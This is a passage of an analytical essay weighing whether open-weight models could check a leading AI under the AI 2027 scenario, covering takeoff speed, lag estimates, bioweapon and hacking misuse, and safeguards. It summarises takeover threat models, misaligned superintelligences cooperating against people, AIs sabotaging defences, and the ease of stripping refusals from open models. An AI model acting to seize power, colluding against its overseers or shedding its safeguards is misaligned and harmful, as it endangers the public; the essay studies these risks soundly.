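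The chip rule can't explain much of the gap measured in October and November, because the models in those comparisons came out before it took effect. Data centres that already served Chinese customers also have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Defences against distillation could have affected those comparisons, but so could several other things. American developers released much stronger models, and Artificial Analysis changed its tests, which slightly lowered Chinese models' scores. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as GLM-5.4, so it would take longer to train in any case. Chinese developers also had trouble with chips well before the new rule. DeepSeek delayed a model in August 2025 after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025).

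The restrictions are more likely to widen the gap in 2027. If Moonshot releases a flagship every twelve months instead of every six, its newest one will on average be six months old instead of three. Even if each flagship is as close to the frontier at release as before, the company's average lag will grow by three months. A six-month lag would become nine, the figure in the forecast that Tom's Hardware reported. The best open model's lag would grow less if other developers released models in between.

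Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more than other Chinese developers on overseas data centres, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its chips. Huawei's chips are much less powerful than Nvidia's. Its upcoming Ascend 950DT can do 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, compared with at least 35 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin, according to figures in Tom's Hardware. Chan expects the gap to widen in the near term, although switching to domestic chips could eventually make Chinese developers less vulnerable to American restrictions. Triolo says 2027 will be critical for finding out whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs.

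## Lag, takeoff speed and decisive advantage

The chip rule and the defences against distillation may set Chinese developers back by a few months in 2027. That delay matters little if AI takes decades to get from human-level research to superintelligence, but a great deal if it takes nine months, as it does in *AI 2027*. That speed is the main reason the scenario leaves out open models.

### The irrelevance argument

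Scott Alexander's argument in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* breaks down into four steps:

1. Open models stay a year or two behind.
2. Takeoff lasts only a year or two.
3. Open models are therefore still close to the level of 2025 when the leaders pass human level.
4. Models that weak can't check a superintelligence.

Kokotajlo was blunter with Dickson, writing that a year is already a long time in AI and that during an intelligence explosion "it is so long that it means irrelevance". Dickson answered that this was not obvious to him or to many other AI researchers, and asked for a survey or paper defending it. Kokotajlo replied that the claim depended on takeoff speed and followed naturally from the takeoff forecast behind *AI 2027*. He had no survey and said he wouldn't trust one, because hardly anyone had thought seriously about the question.

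The reply is logically sound, since a model that is a year behind misses all of a nine-month takeoff. But it depends on a single forecast, which relies partly on a survey. According to Alexander, the team asked AI researchers how much faster their work would go with many AI assistants and no extra computing power, and most said somewhat faster.

### The argument on *AI 2027*'s own dates

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has a superhuman coder in March 2027, a superhuman AI researcher in August and superintelligence in December. The table adds a constant lag, measured from OpenBrain's internal frontier, to each of those dates.

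| Lag | Open superhuman coder | What OpenBrain has by then | Open superhuman researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | July 2027 | A superhuman coder | December 2027 |
| 6 months | September 2027 | A superhuman researcher | February 2028 |
| 9 months | December 2027 | Superintelligence | May 2028 |
| 12 months | March 2028 | Superintelligence, for three months | August 2028 |

Alexander's conclusion holds for any lag of nine months or more, because the open coder then arrives no earlier than superintelligence. With a four-month lag, the open coder arrives five months before superintelligence, so his third step fails. His conclusion might still hold, because an open model that can do all of AI research arrives only in December, the same month OpenBrain reaches superintelligence.

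Four months is also an optimistic estimate of the lag behind internal models, because most published estimates measure the lag behind the best public models. In the second half of 2027, the best model OpenBrain sells is Agent-3-mini. An open model three to ten months behind the best public models, the range of the estimates for 2026, would match Agent-3-mini between October 2027 and May 2028.

### A constant lag hides a growing gap

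A lag in months understates the gap once AI speeds up the leader's research. In June 2027, OpenBrain's algorithmic progress is 10 times as fast as normal, which makes its overall progress about five times as fast. A four-month lag then equals about 20 months of ordinary progress.

| Date in *AI 2027* | Progress multiplier | Overall pace | Ordinary progress in four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 5 months |
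| January 2027 | 3 | 2 | 8 months |
| March 2027 | 4 | 2.5 | 10 months |
| June 2027 | 10 | About 5 | 20 months |
| August 2027 | 25 | 13 | More than 4 years |
| September 2027 | 50 | About 25 | More than 8 years |

A follower in June 2027 would have to be only about 24 days behind to have the same capability gap as a four-month lag in ordinary times. The last column assumes that each pace holds for four months. Since OpenBrain keeps accelerating, the real gap at each date is smaller than the table shows, but it still grows quickly.

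The capability gained in a year of ordinary progress varies. By September, OpenBrain is making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, and *AI 2027* expects it to reach the limits of Agent-4's design soon. A leader that reaches such a limit stops extending its lead until it finds a new approach, and followers can close the gap in the meantime.

### Whether followers speed up too

Anyone who assumes a constant lag also assumes that followers accelerate. If an open developer reaches superhuman coder and superintelligence each four months after OpenBrain does, its takeoff must last nine months, the same as OpenBrain's. That would require the same help from AI, and probably similar computing power.

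A developer gets help from its own model whether or not it publishes the weights. Publishing them gives other developers the same help, and the original developer can use any improvements they publish. This sharing is the best reason to expect open developers to speed up together, but *AI 2027* suggests that it wouldn't be enough. Even with stolen weights, DeepCent moves at only half of OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it lacks computing power. If an open developer had its superhuman coder in July 2027 and then also moved at half pace, its takeoff would last 18 months. It would reach superintelligence in January 2029, and its lag behind OpenBrain would have grown from 4 months to 13.

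Better methods may also help small developers less than large ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that algorithms for the main stage of training improve by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models but only 1.5 for small ones. At those rates, large developers gain a factor of about 16 in three years and small ones a factor of about 3. One possible explanation is that researchers have looked for methods that work at large scale because companies kept building larger models. In that case, developers with few chips might find good methods for small models if they tried.

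### Running copies takes fewer chips than research

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain uses 6% of its computing power in June 2027 to run 250,000 copies of Agent-3 and 25% for experiments. If it already has the 20% share of the world's AI computing power that the scenario gives for August, the copies use about 1.2% of the world total and the experiments 5%. A rival with the same weights and 2% of the world total could run as many copies, but it would have only about 0.8% left for experiments, less than a sixth of what OpenBrain uses.

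Experiments limit OpenBrain's progress. By September it has 300,000 copies of an AI that is better at research than any human, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person, yet algorithmic progress is still only about 50 times as fast as normal. Real companies also use a lot of computing for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to the final training of released models. One of the main disputes about takeoff is whether large amounts of AI labour can make up for a shortage of experiments, and the study that Cunningham and colleagues cite on this question was inconclusive.

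Chips matter more than weights for AI research once several developers have capable models, but weights matter more for work that needs many copies and few experiments, such as finding flaws in software. In August 2027, OpenBrain and DeepCent together have 30% of the world's AI computing power. The owners of the other 70% could run more than 14 million copies of a model like Agent-3 if they had the weights and set their other work aside. They wouldn't set all of it aside, but a twentieth of their computing power could still run over 700,000 copies.

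### How long takeoff might last

Alexander argues that takeoff will be short because AI can improve software without waiting for new factories or chips. Sceptics answer that researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so smarter researchers would soon be waiting for results. Alexander grants that this slows progress but thinks small gains remain, for example because researchers who think faster get more done with the same chips. He expects such gains to compound into a takeoff of about a year.

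The team estimates that progress in 2027 could be up to about five times slower or faster than in the story, a range wide enough to reverse the conclusion about open models. If progress is five times slower, takeoff lasts 45 months, and an open coder with a 12-month lag arrives 33 months before superintelligence. If it is five times faster, takeoff lasts less than two months, and an open coder with even a four-month lag arrives after superintelligence.

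In July 2025 the team pushed back its median date for the superhuman coder by a year and a half, and in December the AI Futures Project published a new model of timelines and takeoff speeds. A later start gives everyone longer to prepare, but it doesn't in itself make open models more relevant, because their relevance depends on how their lag compares with the length of takeoff.

#### A test for self-sustaining acceleration

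Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if developers stopped adding people and chips. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. Ideas also get harder to find, which slows the loop down. The acceleration sustains itself if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

- **The return to research**, meaning how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, which gives a value of 1.
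- **The effect of capability on research**, meaning how much total research effort rises when AI gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. No good measurement exists, so this is the unknown, *x*.
- **The effect of algorithms on capability.** The index rises by about 6.5 points whenever algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient.

The condition is therefore 1 × *x* × 6.5 > 1, or *x* > 0.15, so each point on the index must raise research productivity by more than 15%.

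For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when the benefit of AI to engineers was still doubtful. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity, or about 9% per point, well below 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high. Total research effort also rises by less than engineers' productivity, because research needs chips as well as people.

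The paper's conclusion that the acceleration is not yet self-sustaining is plausible but fragile. The average over 16 points probably hides a rise, since recent models have helped researchers much more than early ones did. The threshold is also uncertain. The paper cites another estimate, that algorithms improve tenfold each year instead of threefold. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% estimate.

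Even a self-sustaining acceleration could be short. Suppose training depends on two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. However good that process becomes, training can't get more than twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call a brief acceleration like this a growth spurt. For open developers, a spurt followed by a stall is much better than the steady acceleration in *AI 2027*, because they can catch up during the stall.

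The paper also reports a pilot study by METR from August 2025, the closest thing to the survey Dickson wanted. It asked how likely it was that growth in effective compute (computing power combined with the efficiency of algorithms) would triple by 2029. The median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster (a forecaster with an excellent record) gave 8%. *AI 2027* has overall progress speeding up about fivefold by June 2027, so most of the people surveyed expected a slower or later takeoff. However, they answered a year before the most striking evidence that AI was doing AI research.

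#### What Anthropic has measured

In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on how much of its own AI research and development Claude does, using a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude "led" 26% of the work by August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, doing large parts under close direction. It was not fully autonomous in any area. About 30,000 agents were working at any time on the company's most-used internal platform.

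The increase is fast, but the share of work Claude leads doesn't directly show how much faster research goes. If that 26% took no time and nothing else changed, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The work that people still do limits the speed, and The Decoder reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* also mentions two weaknesses in the measurement, the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to judge work done by AI.

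In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, its assessment of an Anthropic risk report, METR points out that a large acceleration doesn't require full autonomy. Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that AI which builds its successor unaided has not arrived and is not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

Outsiders might not notice when takeoff begins. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI research with a number similar to the reproduction number of a disease. Each improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles if the number is above 1, and its effects die away if the number is below 1. An AI developer can pass 1 before its progress visibly accelerates, so steady benchmark trends in 2026 don't rule out a short takeoff. Progress can also be rapid while the number is below 1, so rapid gains wouldn't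 prove that takeoff had started.

This evidence is consistent with a takeoff lasting anywhere from months to many years. It shows that developers are automating research quickly, but nobody has shown that the gains are large enough to be self-sustaining. Kokotajlo's answer to Dickson is therefore reasonable as a conditional claim, but its condition is still unproven.

### The case that open weights prevent a decisive advantage

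The last step of the irrelevance argument is that a weaker model can't restrain a stronger one. Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, disputes this in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He objects that *AI 2027* gives the leading AI almost unlimited power while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays about the same, even though the scenario also expects cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, air filters and germ-killing lamps.

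His most detailed example is the engineered disease that the AI uses to kill most people in the race ending. Better air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, quick detection and isolation of infected people by 3, and stronger immune defences by 1.5. Together, these could cut transmission 18-fold, which he thinks would stop even measles from spreading. He expects developers to defend against cyberattacks by using AI to find flaws in their software before release. To counter extremely persuasive AI, he wants people to have an AI on their own devices that is loyal to them and warns them about manipulation.

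Near-frontier open weights would help with all three defences. A city, a hospital or a software company could run a capable model without the leader's permission, and the leader couldn't switch it off. Some of the benefit would last after the leader moved ahead, because a repaired flaw stays repaired and an installed air filter keeps working. Open models can therefore lag behind the leader at times and still be useful, if they help people prepare in time.

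Buterin argues that a high chance of even partial failure could deter an already powerful AI from attacking. A lead is decisive only if its holder can overpower every rival, so defenders may not need to win outright if they can make the outcome uncertain.

Buterin makes this conditional on the leader not controlling local security forces, not being able to hack everyone's defences at once, and not dominating what people read and hear. He expects AI to take longer than *AI 2027* forecasts and says his arguments get stronger with more time. He wants technology to spread so that no one gets far ahead, but does not think that open source alone makes it good to speed up the frontier. In an interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he described his worst case, in which someone makes a sudden leap, finds all the other improvements before anyone else, and "then they take over everything".

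### The case that they do not

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) agrees that hostility to open source becomes riskier if Buterin is right, and that longer timelines leave more room for defence. But he thinks takeoff would be so fast that a six-month lead is probably too big for defenders to counter. An AI six months ahead might find a strategy they hadn't considered, or sabotage their preparations. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier throughout, and at least one of them had an AI that was really on humanity's side.

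Open weights might not provide that, partly because many users of an open model have few chips, whereas Kokotajlo's hopeful case has several companies with large data centres. The world outside OpenBrain has plenty of chips in total, but thousands of owners would have to agree to use them for defence, and on how. OpenBrain can direct its whole share of the world's computing power at one goal, and that share reaches 50% in the slowdown ending.

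Secrecy would leave defenders unsure what to prepare for. Alexander expects companies to release few new models during the intelligence explosion, because they would rather use the computing power to speed up AI progress. Open models could then stay within months of the best models on sale while the companies' internal models moved years ahead. Cunningham and colleagues note that even small differences in technical skill between developers could turn into large differences in power.

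A leader might also use its advantage before the open models catch up. Alexander compares superintelligence to nuclear weapons in the late 1940s, when the United States had them and could expect Russia to get them too. The leader has a strong incentive to act at once, perhaps by bringing about a bloodless change of government in a rival country, and the rival has an incentive to do something desperate first. He thinks a three-month gap between America and China could be enough to cause such a crisis, in which case an open model that arrived six months later would come after the decision to act.

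The defences might be unreliable. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's post, the commenter abramdemski points out that all the best AIs in *AI 2027* have joined the same coalition, so they could withhold the one defence that mattered or build it badly. Open models from independent developers would partly address this by giving people another source of help. But he adds that even hundreds of companies would train similar AIs on similar data. Open models distilled from the leader's models might also share their faults. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, expects several misaligned superintelligences to cooperate against people, much as they do in the Centre for Future Generations' *Loss of Control*.

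Tom Davidson, who has written several studies of takeoff, gives the best reply to Kokotajlo. He thinks a six-month delay is fine, because taking over the world would require physical infrastructure that takes years to build. *AI 2027* expects the leader's AI to transform industry in about a year, but even Alexander is sceptical of that. He compares the build-up to Ford's Willow Run factory, which was producing a bomber every hour three years after the American government asked for it. If the build-up took three years, an open superintelligence with a constant 12-month lag would arrive two years before it was complete.

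Davidson's point weakens the argument that a leader could quickly take over by physical means. It applies less to a leader that uses hacking or political influence, since neither needs new factories. The protection open weights offer therefore depends partly on whether people have secured their computers and institutions before takeoff begins.

### Which combinations support which conclusion

Kokotajlo's more hopeful case allows a lag of three months in a nine-month takeoff, or a third of the takeoff's length. Nobody has tested that proportion, but it gives a rough standard for other cases. Measurements from 2026 suggest an internal lag of 5 to 14 months. Open models with that lag would meet the standard only if takeoff lasted at least three times as long, or 15 to 42 months.

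| Length of takeoff | With a 4-month internal lag | With a 12-month internal lag |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2 months | Open coder comes after superintelligence; no check | Open coder comes after superintelligence; no check |
| 9 months | Open coder comes 5 months before superintelligence; useful for defence, but probably not a check unless the leader needs years to build up physically | Open coder comes 3 months after superintelligence; no check except through earlier preparations or a slow physical build-up |
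| 45 months | Open coder comes 41 months before superintelligence; a check is plausible | Open coder comes 33 months before superintelligence; a check is plausible but less secure |
| No self-sustaining takeoff | Followers stay close; a decisive advantage from AI research alone is unlikely | Followers stay about a year behind; a decisive advantage would need some other source, such as far more chips |

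Alexander therefore didn't need to claim that open models trail by a year or two. He is probably right that open models can't check a superintelligence if takeoff lasts nine months, even if they trail by only four months. If takeoff lasts four years, he is probably wrong even if they trail by a year, provided the lag doesn't grow much during that time and defenders have the chips to run the models.

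## Misuse by non-state actors

An open model far too weak to counter a superintelligence could still help a small group kill many people. In *AI 2027*, after an outside evaluator fine-tunes Agent-3-mini on public data, the model can guide amateurs through making a bioweapon. The scenario treats the danger as contained because the model resists jailbreaks and its weights stay on OpenBrain's servers.

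The scenario relies on similar protection much earlier. In late 2025, Agent-1 could already offer "substantial help to terrorists designing bioweapons", and OpenBrain reassures the government that the model will refuse malicious requests. Anyone with the weights of an equally capable model could train the refusals away. If open-weight models lag by 12 months, one that capable would come out in late 2026, before takeoff begins.

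### An open Agent-3-mini after 4, 12 and 24 months

If a follower publishes the weights of a model as capable as Agent-3-mini, the lag in the table is the time since July 2027, when OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini.

| Lag | Open equivalent | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | November 2027 | 1 month before superintelligence | 5 months before superintelligence |
| 12 months | July 2028 | 7 months after superintelligence | 3 months after superintelligence |
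| 24 months | July 2029 | 19 months after superintelligence | 15 months after superintelligence |

Terrorists would get the model before a superintelligence exists to look for them only if the lag is four months. They would then have one month in the race ending and five months in the slowdown ending, which is little time to equip a laboratory and make a weapon.

The head start grows quickly if progress is slower. If everything after March 2027 took five times as long, which AI 2027 considers plausible, OpenBrain would release Agent-3-mini in November 2028 and reach superintelligence in December 2030. Terrorists would then have an open-weight equivalent of Agent-3-mini for 21 months before superintelligence if open models lagged by four months, 13 months if they lagged by 12, and one month if they lagged by 24.

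These periods are dangerous only if someone wants to use the model for mass killing and the model supplies what they lack. After superintelligence, people are safe only if the stronger AI protects them. Kokotajlo and Dickson disagreed on all these points when discussing *AI 2027*.

### How many groups want mass harm

*AI 2027* predicts no engineered pandemic before the end of 2027, partly because Kokotajlo thinks few groups want to cause one. He told Dickson he would be much more concerned if there were evidence of, say, ten groups that would love to build a pandemic virus and lack only the know-how that an AI could provide. But if some groups in the past decade or two had both the skill and the motive and still did not attack, something else stopped them, and a better AI might not change that.

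Dickson doesn't give a number either. His answer is about the variety of dangerous people, and in *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* he quotes Amodei's worry that unskilled, disturbed individuals would gain the most from an AI that can guide them step by step.

There is little public evidence. Specialists interviewed for *Artificial intelligence* (The Irish Times, 2026) pointed to Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that released the nerve gas sarin on three Tokyo commuter lines in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. The cult had also tried and failed to make biological weapons, so it comes close to Kokotajlo's description. But this is a single case from three decades ago, and the cult's members included trained scientists.

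In July 2026, University of Cambridge researchers reported that militants from the Nigerian group Boko Haram had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, in some cases to help design explosive devices. This shows an armed group using whichever models it can get. It is weaker evidence that such a group would use engineered viruses, because a virus could infect its own members and would be a poor weapon for a group that wants to hold territory.

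Anthropic has disclosed that people used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Anthropic banned and reported the accounts. The disclosure doesn't show that anyone intended an attack, because vaccine researchers need much of the same information as weapon makers. Anthropic could notice these users only because they were on its servers. People who ask a model the same questions on their own machines leave no record with the developer, so interested groups will be hardest to count where open models are most popular.

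The number of groups capable of an attack matters a great deal even when it is small. If each group has a 1% chance of success per year, the chance that at least one of ten groups succeeds is almost 10% per year and about 63% over a decade. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that open models able to help amateurs significantly with bioweapons might cause 100,000 deaths a year in expectation. A 1% yearly chance of an attack that kills ten million people would give the same average.

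The essay nonetheless concludes that publication would do more good than harm, because open models reduce larger dangers later, mainly the loss of human control over AI. Its author would not campaign for such releases, since the deaths are a great harm and the benefits are uncertain. Both the estimate and this conclusion depend on the quantity Kokotajlo and Dickson could not settle.

### Whether open models supply the missing expertise

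Kokotajlo also argued that open models would be too weak before 2028 to build an engineered virus on their own, though they might help people somewhat. The best test of that help is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). The researchers had 153 novices attempt tasks in a real laboratory that involved techniques used for both medicine and weapons. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet. The researchers registered their plan in advance and had independent judges assess the results.

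In the AI group, 5.2% of novices (about four people) completed the whole series, compared with 6.6% (about five) in the internet group. The trial found no benefit from AI, but with so few people finishing, it could easily have missed a modest one. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, although chance could explain the differences.

The result supports Kokotajlo for 2025 and shows that written tests are a poor guide to practical danger. Dickson cites a test of hazardous knowledge on which OpenAI's o1 scored about 87% and human experts 60%, yet models from the next generation did not help more novices complete the laboratory work. But the trial's models are well over a year old, and no comparable trial with 2026 models seems to exist. The trial also tested only novices. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* points out that AI agents can let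 experts explore far more designs than before, and a trial with novices can't detect that danger.

Open models from 2026 have most of the knowledge of closed ones but fewer safeguards. SaferAI, a safety non-profit, found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it.

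CAISI, which tests AI models for the American government, got more mixed results from the same model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 hacking requests that had an openly malicious purpose, but none of the ten tasks that required it to develop an attack without being told of any malicious aim. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models tested, but less often than the other Chinese ones. The two evaluations are compatible if GLM-5.2 reacts mainly to how a request is worded, in which case careful users would find its refusals easier to avoid than careless users would.

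Anyone who runs the model privately can remove even those refusals. Steph Guerra leads work on AI and biotechnology at RAND, an American research institute. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), she reports that her team found this trivial and cheap with the open models it tested. She adds that getting information from a model is one small step towards an attack. The attacker still has to obtain materials, build and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) quotes her as saying in August 2026 that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

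Kokotajlo's premise therefore looks right for 2025 and probably for 2026. It is less certain for 2027, especially in his own scenario, where a model that finished training in late 2025 already gives terrorists substantial help.

### Hacking has more willing users

Many criminals attack computers for money, and they need no laboratory to do it, so the argument that few groups want to do harm does not apply to hacking. A typical attack does much less damage than a pandemic would, but attacks are far more frequent.

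Safeguards barely hindered AISI's tests of how well open models hack. A long simulated attack on a company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cheapest model also made the least progress. The simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there would not guarantee success against a well-protected company.

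Epoch AI tested a more realistic danger in October 2026. Firefox's source code is public, so anyone can see a security fix before users receive the update that contains it. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working one-click exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A one-click exploit is a program that takes advantage of a flaw and needs only a single click from the victim.

Closed models could already do this kind of work. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview built 8 working exploits from 18 Firefox security fixes without human help. Epoch counted releases and Anthropic counted fixes, so the success rates are not comparable. Anthropic limits Mythos Preview to approved customers because of what it can do, but within months of its appearance in April, anyone could download a model with at least some of the same ability.

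Criminals with an exploit still have to reach their victims, avoid detection and make money from the access. But a price of $1,000 removes much of the advantage that a few highly skilled teams used to have.

The same models also help defenders, as Hugging Face found when it used GLM-5.2 during the July break-in. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated. He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can change its own. His point is stronger for organisations with old equipment and few technical staff than for a company like Hugging Face, which could run an open model itself and knew what to ask it.

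*AI 2027* says little about such criminals. In February 2027, Agent-2 is only slightly worse than the best human hackers, and thousands of copies can search for weaknesses in parallel. The scenario discusses the consequences for the Pentagon and for China. With a six-month lag from January, criminals would have a similar model in July 2027, although few could afford to run thousands of copies.

### Whether stronger AI would catch the attackers

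For 2028 onwards, Kokotajlo's argument relies on surveillance by superintelligent AIs, especially once they have access to American intelligence data. If a terrorist group released an organism anyway, he thinks the AIs would know how to stop it or at least limit the damage.

Dickson applied a one-year lag to the slowdown ending. In February 2028, OpenBrain's new model, Safer-3, can offer plans for mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's normal molecules. Such organisms could probably destroy the biosphere. With the lag, anyone could download a model with that ability in February 2029. Dickson asked how the capability could be terrifying in 2028 but not worth mentioning a year later.

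Kokotajlo's answer is consistent, because people in early 2028 fear an AI that nobody can yet defend against, and a year later defenders would have a much stronger one. But in the race ending, the superintelligence that is supposed to protect against terrorists later kills most people. His answer therefore works only if the leader's AI is aligned with human interests.

In February 2026, Dickson replied that the policing would have to cover most users of open models worldwide, and that governments would have to set it up within about two years. He thinks no country could do this alone, even with the technical means, because other countries would not accept it. He also notes that Amodei wants a strong norm against the tools of AI-enabled totalitarianism, including mass surveillance. He argues that open models are already beginning to offer dangerous help in biology, while the superintelligences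 do not exist yet.

His last point is the strongest, because it applies to any takeoff slow enough for open models to arrive first. He probably exaggerates how much surveillance is necessary. An attacker needs DNA, equipment and somewhere to work, so authorities could monitor the suppliers without reading everyone's conversations with an AI. Such checks would miss some attackers, such as those in the Centre for Future Generations' Take-off scenario, who find a laboratory that doesn't check its orders.

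### Whether a slowdown lengthens the exposed period

The scenario's own dates give only limited support to Dickson's worry that a slowdown gives terrorists more time with open models. With a four-month lag, the slowdown lengthens the exposed period before superintelligence from one month to five, but with a lag of nine months or more, neither ending has an exposed period.

A long pause would leave more time for misuse. Under Plan A, superintelligence arrives in 2040, so if an open model reached the dangerous level in 2031, people could misuse it for nine years. Plan A partly anticipates this, since it expects developers to secure model weights once AIs match top human experts.

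A pause also has an advantage that Dickson's argument leaves out. If the leaders stop improving their models, open developers who catch up will have nobody left to copy, so open models may stop getting more dangerous while defences keep improving. This advantage is lost if open developers go on to build more capable models than the leaders have. Dickson's argument is therefore a good reason to include open developers in a pause, but a weaker reason to reject one.

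### The lag as time to prepare

AISI describes the lag as preparation time. For a few months, defenders can use the strongest closed models while attackers have no equally capable model without safeguards. A software company can use those months to find and fix flaws in its software, but the fixes protect customers only once they are installed.

Mozilla's work on Firefox shows what defenders can achieve. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the browser in February 2026. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high-severity, almost a fifth as many high-severity flaws as it fixed in all of 2025, and sent the fixes to hundreds of millions of users. In April, with access to Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes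 Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* credits both the models and the company's improved techniques for directing them, so a company that only buys access may benefit much less.

Many organisations waste the time they gain. The median time companies took to patch critical flaws rose from 32 days in 2024 to 43 in 2025, according to Verizon figures in Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026). The security firm Dream saw one attacker produce a working exploit nine hours after a critical flaw was disclosed, then aim it at government customers.

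Even well-run updates can be too slow. In Anthropic's tests with Windows fixes, Mythos Preview produced eight working exploits within 18 hours, according to SecurityWeek. Windows fixes typically take seven days to reach 90% of an organisation's managed devices, and those devices usually are not forced to restart until day 11.

The lag between closed and open models helps defenders more with old flaws than with new fixes. If open models trail by six months, defenders can spend those months fixing flaws that have been in their software for years. But each fix they publish also reveals where the flaw was. Once an open model can turn fixes into exploits, attackers will have a working exploit for most new flaws before a company that takes 43 days to install updates has fixed them, however long the original lag was.

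Defenders get more time to prepare if an open developer delays releasing its weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai's security testing held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, permanently require organisations to register for their most capable hacking models. Two weeks is enough to warn the makers of important software, but the median company needs three times as long to install a critical fix.

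*A year to fix security* says that Glasswing and Daybreak, Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes to help organisations repair their software, did a lot of good before open models caught up. It warns that just about anyone with some savings can now run the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash day and night. This is a slight exaggeration, because the model has 320 billion parameters and would take up about 170 gigabytes of memory at the precision OpenAI used for gpt-oss-120b, far more than an ordinary laptop has. Renting three 80-gigabyte chips at $2 an hour each would cost about $4,300 a month, which a ransomware gang could afford more easily than a teenager.

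Preparation takes longer in biology. Guerra's team at RAND proposes a strategy with four kinds of defence:

- limits on dangerous information, through stronger model safeguards and controlled access;
- screening of orders for DNA and RNA, so that attackers can't get the materials;
- monitoring that detects misuse early;
- a rapid response, and the ability to trace an attack to its source, which may deter people from trying.

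Publishing a model's weights undermines the first defence and means the developer can no longer help with monitoring. DNA screening and a rapid response work equally well whichever model the attacker used. But governments need years to build laboratories, stockpiles and screening systems, so a lag of four to ten months is only long enough to finish work that is already under way. If they don't start until a closed model shows the dangerous ability, they will have wasted most of the useful time.

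Defenders also need to know what a new open model can do. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the paper's proposed standards for testing, and most met none. For the other 36, outsiders may discover a dangerous ability only after the weights are public.

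### Safeguards that might survive publication

Petropoulos and colleagues report that Hugging Face hosts thousands of "uncensored" models, including hundreds made from gpt-oss. Analysts at CTC at West Point, a research centre on terrorism, caution that removing refusals from the largest models may not work and often makes them worse. RAND's team, however, found refusals easy to remove. The results may differ because the models differ, but a safeguard that fails on some capable models offers little protection because an attacker can choose which one to download.

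Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is a more fundamental defence, because the model never learns it. Filtering has withstood malicious fine-tuning better than other defences, but the most recent large example is only partly encouraging. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro still solves about four-fifths of a demanding set of hacking problems, even though hacking data was filtered out. Hacking relies heavily on ordinary programming skill, which no developer wants to remove.

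Filtering may work better for biology, where more of the danger lies in specialised knowledge. But removing that knowledge also makes a model less useful to people who develop vaccines and antidotes. The evaluator in *AI 2027* made Agent-3-mini dangerous by training it on public data, and a filtered model would have to withstand the same kind of training. GovAI adds that AI agents can now help people undo the data filtering in open models built specifically for biology, which used to take more expertise.

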